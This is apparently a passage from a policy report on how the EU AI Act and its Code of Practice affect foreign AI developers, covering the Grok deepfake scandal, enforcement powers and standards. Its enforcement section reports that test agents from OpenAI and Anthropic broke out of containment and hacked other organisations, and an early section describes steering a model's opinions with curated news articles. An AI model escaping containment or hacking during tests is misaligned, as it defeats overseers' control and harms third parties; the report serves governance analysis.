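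A model built in Europe can still give inconsistent answers across European languages. Barmettler asked about each referendum in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same vote in all four languages 98% of the time, but Mistral's model did so only 50% of the time.

Barmettler tested no models from Switzerland or Singapore, which have two of the more interesting projects. Switzerland's public universities built Apertus from scratch and published its training data as well as its weights. Outsiders can therefore examine what went into the model, which is valuable even if its answers turn out to resemble those of other models. Several versions of Singapore's SEA-LION adapt foreign open-weight models, including Qwen, to South-East Asian languages, which is cheaper than training from scratch.

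The cheaper route may work as well for changing a model's opinions on particular subjects. Waight and colleagues changed Llama 2's answers about China with 6,400 news articles, a quantity that any ministry or newspaper archive could supply. The same method could teach a foreign model to describe Indonesian history or Korean politics as local people do. But Llama 2 was a small model that knew little Chinese, and a large model that has already read a lot about a subject may be harder to change. Changing a model's general moral outlook is presumably harder still, since Chinese companies control every stage of training and their models still answer moral surveys more like Americans.

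### How far origin decides

A model's country of origin strongly affects its answers when a government has picked the subjects, requires approval before release and checks the results. At present, this mostly applies to Chinese models answering questions about Chinese politics. The effect is weaker on foreign policy, where models tend to favour the country that built them, but the language of the question matters about as much. On family, sexuality and ordinary domestic policy, the differences between countries are small or undetectable, and models from different companies can differ more than models from different countries.

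The country that builds a model therefore determines only part of its values. A developer, or a government with power over it, can give a model particular opinions that persist for most users. Neither the United States nor China has done this on more than a narrow range of subjects, and the rest of a model's outlook comes largely from text and training methods that developers share across borders. For example, a country that switches from an American supplier to a Chinese one will get different answers about Taiwan but similar advice about divorce.

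This could change if either government began to audit models for a wider set of values. China's experience suggests that developers can comply when they have to, and the technique is not specific to China. It is less clear whether regulators in the EU or Brazil could get the same result from a foreign company.

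## Do outside rules change the models or only the paperwork?

China's regulators can make a developer change its model because they can refuse to approve the service. The EU has no approval stage for general-purpose models, so a company can release one there without waiting for permission, as long as it has done certain work beforehand and can document it. Outsiders see little of that work, so it is hard to tell whether it changes the model or only adds paperwork. But companies have now published enough dated documents for a partial answer. The scandal in early 2026 over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, adds a case in which a product's behaviour visibly changed.

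### What the AI Act requires of developers

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists the duties of every GPAI developer. The developer must document how it trained and tested the model, including the test results, and give this to the AI Office on request. It must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of its training content using the AI Office's template. Open-source developers don't have to prepare the documentation for the AI Office or for those companies unless their model carries systemic risk.

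Most of this doesn't change the model. The copyright policy is an exception, because the developer has to identify and respect rights holders' opt-outs. If a French newspaper opts out, the developer has to keep its articles out of the training data. Customers in Brazil then also get a model trained without those articles, unless the developer trains a separate one for Europe.

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists further duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must notify the Commission of the model under Article 52. Under Article 55 they must assess and reduce the risks, report incidents, and protect the model against cyberattack. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are presumed to have systemic risk. *From Code to Compliance*, a brief by Prović (2025) for the think tank Interface, puts the number of such models at about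 33 in July 2025. The Commission can change this threshold and is reviewing it.

The duty to reduce risks is the most likely to change how a model behaves, but the law does not specify how to reduce them. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice gives more detail, though its opening page states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law.

### The safety chapter, step by step

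*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company to begin by writing a framework that describes how it will judge and reduce the risks of its models. The framework must forecast when the company expects a model to reach the next level of danger, and disclose whether and how governments influence its release decisions. The company must complete the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five working days, and reassess it at least once a year.

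The company then has to search for risks itself, but it must always include four, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025): chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, loss of human control over a model, and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, runs state-of-the-art evaluations, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. Some testing has to be open-ended, so that testers have a chance of finding behaviour nobody predicted.

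The company decides whether a risk is acceptable by using tiers it sets in advance. The tiers have to be measurable and describe what a model can do, and at least one has to lie beyond the current model's abilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) has three tiers for hacking. A tier 2 model can, for example, automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. If a model's risk is too high with a safety margin included, the company can't proceed. It has to add safeguards and reassess the risk, and if necessary restrict the model, withdraw it or never release it.

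The company chooses its own safeguards, but they have to withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. It also has to protect the weights from theft until it publishes or deletes them. Oddly, a developer has no security duties under the Code for a model that is less capable than some open-weight model. Strong open-weight releases, many of them Chinese, therefore each free a few more developers from protecting their weights.

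Independent evaluators have to test the model before release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the company is exempt if it has already shown the model to be comparably safe, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after a reasonable effort. After release, the company has to give outside researchers free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 working days.

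The company puts all this in a Model Report for the AI Office and explains there why it considers the risks acceptable. The report includes the standing instructions given to the model, the topics it should refuse, at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and the company's development plans for the next six months. The company has to provide the report by the time the model goes on the market, but the AI Office can allow another 15 working days for the full version. The AI Office may therefore read the justification after the model is released.

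If something goes wrong, the company has to report it quickly:

| What the model helped to cause | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

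The deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

How far a company can limit these steps to Europe depends mostly on whether they apply to the model itself or to its documentation.

| Step | Can the company do it for Europe alone? |
|---|---|
| Framework | The document, yes. Much of the process it describes happens during development, before there is a European version |
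| Evaluations and outside tests | Only if Europe gets a different model. Otherwise the results apply to every copy |
| Decision to release | Yes. The company can hold a model back in Europe and sell it elsewhere |
| Filtering training data, or retraining | Only by maintaining a second model |
| Filters on requests and answers, staged access | Yes |
| Protecting the weights | No, if the same weights serve every market |
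| Model Reports and incident reports | Yes |

So a company could follow much of the chapter worldwide without altering its model, by testing it once for everybody and guarding one set of weights. Only data filtering and retraining would change what a user in Japan gets, and the Code lists both among several options.

### Who has signed

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories. Six are large American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

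The list is a little shorter than in August 2025, when Kroet (2025) reported about 26 first signatories, but the leading names are the same as in January 2026. Most of the small companies probably have no model with systemic risk, in which case the safety chapter doesn't apply to them.

Meta has not signed the Code, and neither have DeepSeek, Alibaba or the other main Chinese developers. The law still applies to whatever they put on the EU market, and Prović expects companies that haven't signed to face closer scrutiny. Their absence matters because they have released many of the most capable open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove.

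### What companies changed after the Code appeared

If the Code changed how companies manage risk, they would probably have revised their safety frameworks around its publication on 10 July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the dates of five American developers' frameworks. OpenAI's, from April 2025, and Anthropic's, from May, came before the final Code. Meta's followed on 14 July, xAI's on 20 August and Google DeepMind's on 22 September.

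Meta's revision weakens the evidence for even that modest effect, because Meta revised its framework four days after the Code came out and never signed the Code. Four days is also very little time to rewrite a policy in response to a final text. But companies had been reading and commenting on drafts for months, and even OpenAI and Anthropic could have been adjusting to rules they saw coming, so the dates don't settle much either way.

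OpenAI's newer document is easier to trace to outside rules because it names the laws it was written to meet. OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May, about two months before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. It is both the company's public summary of the framework that the Code requires and its framework under California's SB 53.

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped harmful manipulation from the risk categories in its Preparedness Framework, the internal policy it has used since 2023 (Marchetti, 2026, *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*). Its new Frontier Governance Framework covers manipulation again, with election interference and influence operations as examples. The Code is the likelier reason, because it requires coverage of manipulation, while SB 53 is concerned with mass casualties and billion-dollar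 damage, which excludes most influence operations.

But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and publishes no measurable tiers for it, although the Code requires them for every compulsory risk. It publishes three tiers each for hacking, biological and similar weapons, and loss of control. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits manipulation better than testing a model beforehand. That is reasonable for influence operations, which depend on what many accounts do over weeks. OpenAI may also have given the AI Office more detail in the unredacted version. Judging by the public evidence, the Code has made OpenAI name manipulation as a risk but has not yet made it set a limit.

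Parts of the document apply only in Europe. The board of OpenAI Ireland oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes", while a different company in the group is responsible for compliance in the United States. The promise to consider updating Model Reports every six months appears in a passage about models subject to the AI Act. This fits Christoph's expectation that companies will vary their paperwork by market and keep the same model.

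It is harder to say who deserves credit for outside testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), published four months after the Code, describes third-party assessments as a way to validate the company's safety claims and guard against blind spots. OpenAI's later framework says the company "may" seek input from independent evaluators, whereas the Code requires their involvement unless an exception applies.

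OpenAI gave its fullest account of its compliance in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, published on 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began. It presents most of this compliance as practices the company had followed for years: testing before release, publishing a report with each major model, bringing in outside experts, and maintaining the Model Spec. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, because acting voluntarily makes it look more responsible than complying with a rule. Still, the account describes no model that OpenAI retrained, delayed or withheld because of the Code.

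It does mention one change to the products' output. OpenAI attaches provenance data to the images its models make and adds an invisible watermark that can survive if someone removes the data. It is extending these measures to audio and working on text, which it links to its commitments under a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content. That code is backed by a legal duty. From 2 December 2026, generative systems that were already on the EU market before August must mark their output in a machine-readable form (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). OpenAI mentions no plan to limit the marks to Europe, and doing so would make little sense, because a fake recording made in Canada can reach Germany in seconds.

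The Code has also influenced a template for other developers' frameworks. In November 2025, METR, an independent American organisation that evaluates frontier models, drafted a sample framework for a hypothetical developer. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the EU chapter, and secondarily on SB 53 and on what company policies have in common. Any developer that starts from this template will end up with a partly European document, even if it sells nothing in Europe.

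### Whether the Code wrote down existing practice

A sceptic can accept all of this and still argue that the EU copied the American laboratories, and there is good evidence for that. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched the safety frameworks and model reports of more than a dozen companies for passages relevant to each safety measure in the Code's third draft. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

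The mapping doesn't prove that companies already complied. Stelling and colleagues say their report is not a guide to legal compliance, and a relevant passage may fall well short of what a measure requires. Their sources are also public statements, which can make companies' practices look better than they are. And if five companies out of a dozen or more addressed a measure, several others may not have. But the mapping does make it very hard to argue that Brussels invented most of the chapter.

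Prović, an officer at the AI Office writing in a personal capacity, reaches a similar conclusion. Prović argues that the Code mostly gives legal weight to norms that had already emerged, including the voluntary commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and that exporting new rules was never its main purpose. The EU added precision about which risks to test, when to test them and how to record the results, as well as the threat of a penalty.

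In AI Frontiers, Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the Code's drafts, makes the best case that the Code went further than companies' own frameworks. In July 2025 no company's framework fully covered the four risks that the Code requires companies to address. Anthropic's didn't address manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control. Companies typically checked whether a model had reached some dangerous capability, without estimating how likely or severe the resulting harm would be. Independent evaluation was voluntary. Papadatos also reads the Code as not covering models that a company uses only internally, where some of the risk of losing control arises.

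These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Code defines "best practice" by what developers of the most advanced models accept as the best available method, and it often requires them to match the state of the art. If Anthropic develops a better test for biological risk, xAI may have to adopt something as good. A European rule would then change an American company's behaviour, but the content of the rule would come from another American company. The EU's contribution is to make the slower companies catch up and to stop the leaders from quietly dropping a practice when it becomes expensive. The first effect would be visible in companies such as xAI, but the second might go unnoticed for years because the leaders would simply be continuing what they already do.

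### Grok and sexualised images of real people

In January 2026, users of X, Musk's social network, were asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and Grok was posting the results publicly. One image put Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a Politico report.

Governments used the powers they already had. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Some of the pressure came from within the United States, where California's attorney general also investigated.

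xAI responded within days. It first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, and that this applied to all users. It treated newly generated pictures differently, promising to block images of real people in bikinis or underwear only in places where they are illegal. An announcement doesn't prove that the filters worked, but the company's intentions were clear enough. It accepted one limit everywhere and another only where the law left it no choice.

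The location of the victims can explain only part of why the limit was worldwide. A filter applied only in Europe would not have protected Busch from a user in Texas, and the picture would still have reached Sweden, but the same is true of generated pictures. Perhaps xAI thought that altering a stranger's photograph did more damage to its reputation, or perhaps it conceded as little as it thought it could.

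The AI Act had little to do with this. xAI had signed the Code's safety chapter, but the four compulsory risks don't include sexual images of individuals. At most, the company might have owed the AI Office an incident report within 15 days, and only if a model with systemic risk produced the images and they seriously harmed someone's health or breached EU laws on fundamental rights.

EU lawmakers then filled the gap using the Digital Omnibus, a bill the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act. In March 2026 members of the European Parliament proposed adding a ban on "nudifier" systems, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records. Parliament and the member states agreed on the ban on 7 May. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026),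 and the ban has applied since 2 December. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the ban through when the Act already had a procedure for adding prohibitions.

The ban covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the ban applies both to tools designed for the purpose and to any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material because it lacks reasonable safeguards. The second category could include a general chatbot like Grok. It is less clear that the ban would apply to a picture of a minister in a bikini, since a bikini covers the parts that the text mentions.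 The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

The ban can't have caused the changes to Grok, which came almost eleven months before it applied. It does make those changes harder for xAI to reverse in Europe, and it gives other developers a reason to build similar filters. But it covers only systems sold, deployed or used in the EU, so a filter that works only there would be enough to comply. EDRi points out that companies may go on exporting AI systems that the EU prohibits at home. This is far from a Brussels effect, and is roughly what Siegmann and Anderljung expected of bans. According to UA.News, the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on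 the ban's first day.

The Grok episode uncomfortably resembles Chinese censorship. In both cases, officials objected to a specific kind of output that anyone could check for by typing a request, and they could block the service if it continued. Companies changed what users saw. Under the Code, companies are meant to do something more ambitious, which is to carefully manage risks that may never materialise, and outsiders can't check that in the same way.

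### Where each change took effect

The changes fall into three groups, though the causes are often mixed.

Changed worldwide:

- Grok's account on X stopped editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing. Several governments had put pressure on xAI, using laws other than the AI Act.
- OpenAI is extending its provenance marks from images to audio, and later to text. It gives an EU code as one reason, but it had begun marking images before.

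Changed only in some markets:

- X promised to block generated images of real people in bikinis or underwear where the law forbids them.
- Nudification systems became illegal in the EU in December 2026. Developers can still offer them elsewhere, and most of the popular sites were still reachable from Europe when the ban began.

Changed only on paper, as far as the public record goes:

- OpenAI restored manipulation to its list of serious risks, with no measurable tiers.
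- OpenAI gave its Irish board a formal role in overseeing risk and added a six-monthly check of its Model Reports for the EU.
- Google DeepMind and xAI issued frameworks soon after the Code appeared, but nobody has traced a change in a particular model to them.
- Signatories now owe the AI Office unredacted Model Reports. These could reveal changes to the models themselves, but the public gets only summaries.

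## Can the EU enforce its rules on foreign developers?

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand answers from developers, test their models itself, fine them and shut a model out of the European market. Before then, the AI Office had to rely on what developers put in their Model Reports. By early December, the Commission had publicly used only the mildest of these powers, sending questions. Its first serious case involves agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked other organisations during tests, which is awkward because the AI Act exempts most testing before release.

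### From a letter to a fine

The Commission prefers to start with a conversation. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal technical dialogues with developers as the AI Office's first tool of choice, and reserves the formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough. Those powers run from mild to severe:

1. **Request for information.** Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can demand a developer's documentation and anything else it needs to judge compliance. Its letter has to state the legal basis, the purpose, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.
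2. **Evaluation of the model.** *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test a model if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can do this itself or appoint independent experts.
3. **Required measures.** *Article 93* allows the Commission to require a developer to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The developer can offer commitments instead, which the Commission can make binding before it closes the matter.
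4. **Restriction, withdrawal or recall.** The same article allows the Commission to limit a model's sale in the EU or have the developer take it off the market.
5. **Fine.** *Article 101* covers breaches of the Act, whether deliberate or negligent, and also punishes developers that ignore any of the earlier steps. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, a set of procedural rules from July 2026, makes the evaluation power stronger than the Act alone suggests. Testers can request access to the model's weights, its source code and the machines that host it, up to the full access the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off its logs so that it can't see which tests they run. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has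 preliminary evidence of a breach. Before imposing a fine, though, it has to send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

The EU cannot yet enforce the Act against older models. For general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025, the Act applies only from August 2027 (European Commission, 2025).

### What the largest fine would cost

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage matters only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. A start-up with a turnover of €40 million could be fined up to €15 million, more than a third of its turnover, even though 3% would be only €1.2 million.

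The Commission must keep fines proportionate and take account of what a developer has promised under the Code of Practice. Real fines may therefore be far below the maximum. In July the Commission imposed penalties totalling €890 million on Google under the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). That is less than a tenth of what Alphabet could owe under the AI Act.

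For a large developer, exclusion from the European market is a bigger threat than a fine. Suppose a company sells €20 billion a year worldwide, a quarter of it in Europe. The largest possible fine would be €600 million, while losing the European market would cost it €5 billion in sales a year. But exclusion would also deprive European hospitals and businesses of the company's model, so the Commission will probably hesitate to block a model except in an emergency.

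### The first cases

- **July 2026.** OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the break-ins, including OpenAI's at Hugging Face, before they told the public, according to officials quoted by The Indian Express.
- **Late August.** The Commission sent its first formal requests for information. The law firm article on Mondaq dates them to 29 August. But Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received some.
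- **9 October.** Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).
- **October.** The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about the break-ins, including whether they had affected organisations based in the EU.
- **4 December.** Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January.

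The August requests covered two subjects, one of which was safety. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays an interview by the news site Euractiv, the Commission asked how laboratories stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor a model after release. Some leading developers received no request because the AI Office had already been in close contact with them.

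The copyright questions went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the informal talks. Virkkunen said about 20 companies received these questions and about ten received the safety questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq reports more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone, but that may be the total for both groups.

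Virkkunen also said the Commission's letters came with guidance on how outside evaluations should work. The guidance could matter as much as the questions, because a developer that expects another letter next year has a reason to organise its tests as it describes, even though no legislature or standards committee has approved it.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model is put on the market or into service (Mishcon de Reya). A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law, applies the exemption to companies' product research as well as to pure science (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The European Commission also lists such work among the Act's exemptions. If OpenAI and Anthropic were testing unreleased models, the Act appears not to cover the break-ins, as some lawyers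 argue.

The Commission disagrees. One of its officials, quoted by Punto Informatico in October, accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

If the Act begins to apply only at the moment of escape, the developer had no duty under it to prevent the escape. The Commission could require an incident report and repairs, but it would have trouble punishing poor precautions. Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, and an attack on a real company happens in real-world conditions. But the developer meant to test in isolation, and a court may not accept that an accident turns a laboratory test into a real-world one.

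The Commission would have a better argument if the agents ran on models already on sale in Europe, because testing those models could hardly count as testing before release. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that a developer's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk covers a model's whole life, including its development. In September, the Commission declined to discuss particular model versions or whether they were available in the EU, according to etailment.

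Before the incidents, Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote about the related problem of models that a company uses only internally. The Act covers an AI system that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU. Under a recital, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. On this reading, an unreleased model that writes code for a company's European staff could already be subject to the Act.

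However, the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before release. Pistillo calls the Act's coverage of internal use an open question, and thinks that testing before a company starts using a model internally is probably exempt. California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use, so it may be the better law for this kind of incident.

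The companies could also object to the timing. In July they already had duties under the Act, but the Commission could not fine anyone until 2 August. A security weakness that lasted beyond that date would be easier to punish than the break-ins. The Commission may be preparing a case that focuses more on the companies' preparations than on the break-ins. People familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

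### Forty people and a panel

Before the new powers took effect, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). At the end of July the Commission announced 38 more people for the office (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Few of them seem to have joined the safety unit by autumn, since a New York Times article of 27 September still gave the unit's size as about 40 (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

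If those 40 people supervised only the ten or so developers that received safety questions, each developer would have about four supervisors. Christoph notes that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The AI Office can get help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel can ask the Commission to send a developer questions, and it can issue a formal alert about a dangerous model, which is one of the grounds for an evaluation. Its members can also carry out evaluations. But Christoph thinks very few independent people are qualified to test frontier models. The July rules may leave even fewer available, because the Commission has to consider whether an expert has had a contract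 with the developer in the past year, and a good evaluator may well have had one.

The Commission can obtain information more easily than expertise. Employees can report violations through a confidential whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer. The Commission is also building secure facilities where it can test the most advanced models itself. According to Axios (2026), the Commission is working on a framework for testing models before release. Until the facilities and framework are ready, the AI Office will depend heavily on what developers and their chosen evaluators report.

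Some of the Commission's usual allies are impatient. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, has complained that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission works too slowly for AI. He is right about the staffing, but four months is not unusually slow. Christoph compares the AI Office with the team that enforces the Digital Services Act. That law's main duties for large platforms took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The platform team was larger and had years of experience with competition cases.

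### What Washington has done

Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and his ambassador has warned Europe that it depends on American data centres and AI hardware. In December 2025 the administration barred five prominent Europeans from the United States, Fortune reported. According to Kroet, they included Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and others who had been important to the EU's campaign against online hate speech and disinformation. Although the visa bans had nothing to do with the AI Act, they punished individuals for their part in European policy, which might make an official more reluctant to sign a fine against OpenAI.

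The June export-control order against Anthropic's models was more disruptive, though Washington justified it on national security grounds, not as retaliation for European rules. The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) quotes Virkkunen insisting that Europe remained a trusted partner. Still, the order showed how quickly the American government could cut off access if it wanted to retaliate.

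So far these measures haven't stopped the Commission from enforcing its older laws. It fined Google seven months after the visa bans and a few weeks after the export order. In September Google stopped favouring its other services in its search results. This is evidence that Europe doesn't always give way when a decision hurts an American company. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, because a search page is fairly easy to change for one region and the Commission knows much more about search engines than about how to contain an AI agent.

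The Commission appears more cautious about AI. The New York Times reported in September that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate it more heavily, because they feared the economic and geopolitical consequences if other countries didn't follow. The same fears could affect how firmly the Commission enforces its existing rules.

The Commission can also delay imposing a fine. It has five years from the breach to do so, or five years from the end of a continuing breach. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts the five-year period, up to a limit of ten years (longer if the case goes to court). The Commission could therefore set a case aside during a trade dispute in 2027 and return to it in 2030. Until then, the developer would have little reason to make an expensive change, and by 2030 it would probably have replaced the model several times.

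### Chinese developers and downloaded models

Neither dpa nor TVN24 names the Chinese companies that received questions. McNeil mentions DeepSeek among the companies the expanded AI Office will monitor, but that doesn't establish that DeepSeek received a letter. None of the main Chinese developers has signed the Code, so the Commission has fewer promises to hold them to. It may also have learned less about them through informal talks.

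The EU's power over a Chinese company depends on how the company reaches Europeans. If it sells access through an app or a cloud service, the Commission can restrict the service, and the company loses revenue. Regulators can also put pressure on the app stores that distribute the service, as one did with DeepSeek under data protection law. In May 2025 Meike Kamp, a German data protection commissioner, asked DeepSeek to meet EU rules on transferring personal data or withdraw its app. DeepSeek did neither, so the next month Kamp asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their German stores, according to Mediafax's *O aplicație de inteligență artificială riscă să fie eliminată*. Italy had blocked the app earlier that year.

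Restricting access to the EU market is much less effective against developers of open-weight models, because an order to withdraw a model doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded, and the developer may have no European sales to lose. The EU can fine a developer up to €15 million even if it has no revenue, but collecting the fine from a company without assets in Europe would be difficult.

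The EU can much more easily enforce its rules against European companies that use these models. Siemens, for example, has built Alibaba's Qwen into software for managing products from design to disposal, according to an article from Internet Law Review. Siemens is responsible for its own product, but using Qwen doesn't make it responsible for how Alibaba trained the model. Siemens would generally become the model's provider only if modifying Qwen took more than a third of the computation used to train it originally. Ordinary fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of that.

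Alibaba therefore normally remains the provider. Even for an open-source model, it must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If an open-source model carries systemic risk, Alibaba must also document it for the AI Office and assess and reduce the risk. The Commission can easily reach Siemens, but Siemens has few duties concerning the model itself, and Alibaba, which does have those duties, is in China. This also leaves a safety gap. Someone can strip out a model's safeguards with far less than a third of its training computation, so a European firm that did this would usually still not count as the model's provider.

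The position is less clear if a developer's licence forbids use in the EU, as Meta's notice did. The developer can then argue that it never put the model on the European market. If a European firm builds the model into a product anyway, the Commission may have to treat that firm as the provider. The Commission could then hold a firm within its reach responsible, but a firm that only downloaded the weights can't go back and filter the training data or run the tests the original developer skipped.

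### What would prove the sceptics right or wrong

Leicht predicts that Europe will retreat when a rule seriously hurts an American company. He would look right if the Commission dropped the planned proceedings after a threat from Washington, or closed them without requiring anything new. A short delay beyond January would be little evidence of this. The EU would also be weaker if the Court of Justice ruled that the testing exemption covers the break-ins, but that would be because of how legislators wrote the Act. They could amend it, though probably against strong American objections.

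A fine alone wouldn't prove him wrong, since a company with tens of billions in sales can pay a few hundred million euros without changing its behavior. A binding commitment to contain agents better during tests would be much stronger evidence, particularly if it were still in force a year or two later despite American protests. OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly limit such a commitment to Europe, because they test a model before there is a separate European version of it. But both companies have other reasons to improve containment after the incidents in July, so the Commission could claim credit only for changes beyond what they had already planned.

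## Who writes the technical standards

If the Commission opens its cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, it will have to decide whether they contained their agents well enough, and no harmonised standard defines good containment. The committees that write technical standards for the AI Act have so far worked on particular uses of AI, such as hiring, rather than on frontier models. But the same procedure could later produce standards for the models, and it lets small countries, campaign groups and American companies take part directly in drafting texts with legal force across the EU.

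### From a request to a legal presumption

Since 1985 many EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. For AI, the process starts with a formal request from the European Commission, as the Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions. The Commission sent its request in 2023, before the AI Act became law, to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. It sent them an amended version in 2025. CEN and CENELEC had already set up a joint committee on AI, called JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission's FAQ lists the ten subjects the request covers, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

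Experts from the national bodies write each draft in working groups. The national bodies then open the draft to public comment (the enquiry) and normally hold a formal vote on the final text. Seven Commission officials have registered as observers, five of them from the AI Office's compliance unit. They can explain the law and point out problems, but they don't draft or vote. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of detail and how the standards fitted together.

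The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request. It can refuse the standard but can't rewrite the technical content. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, and companies that follow the standard then get the presumption of conformity. In practice, this moves the burden of proof from the company to any authority that doubts its compliance. A member state or the European Parliament can still object after citation, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

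### Where outsiders can change the text

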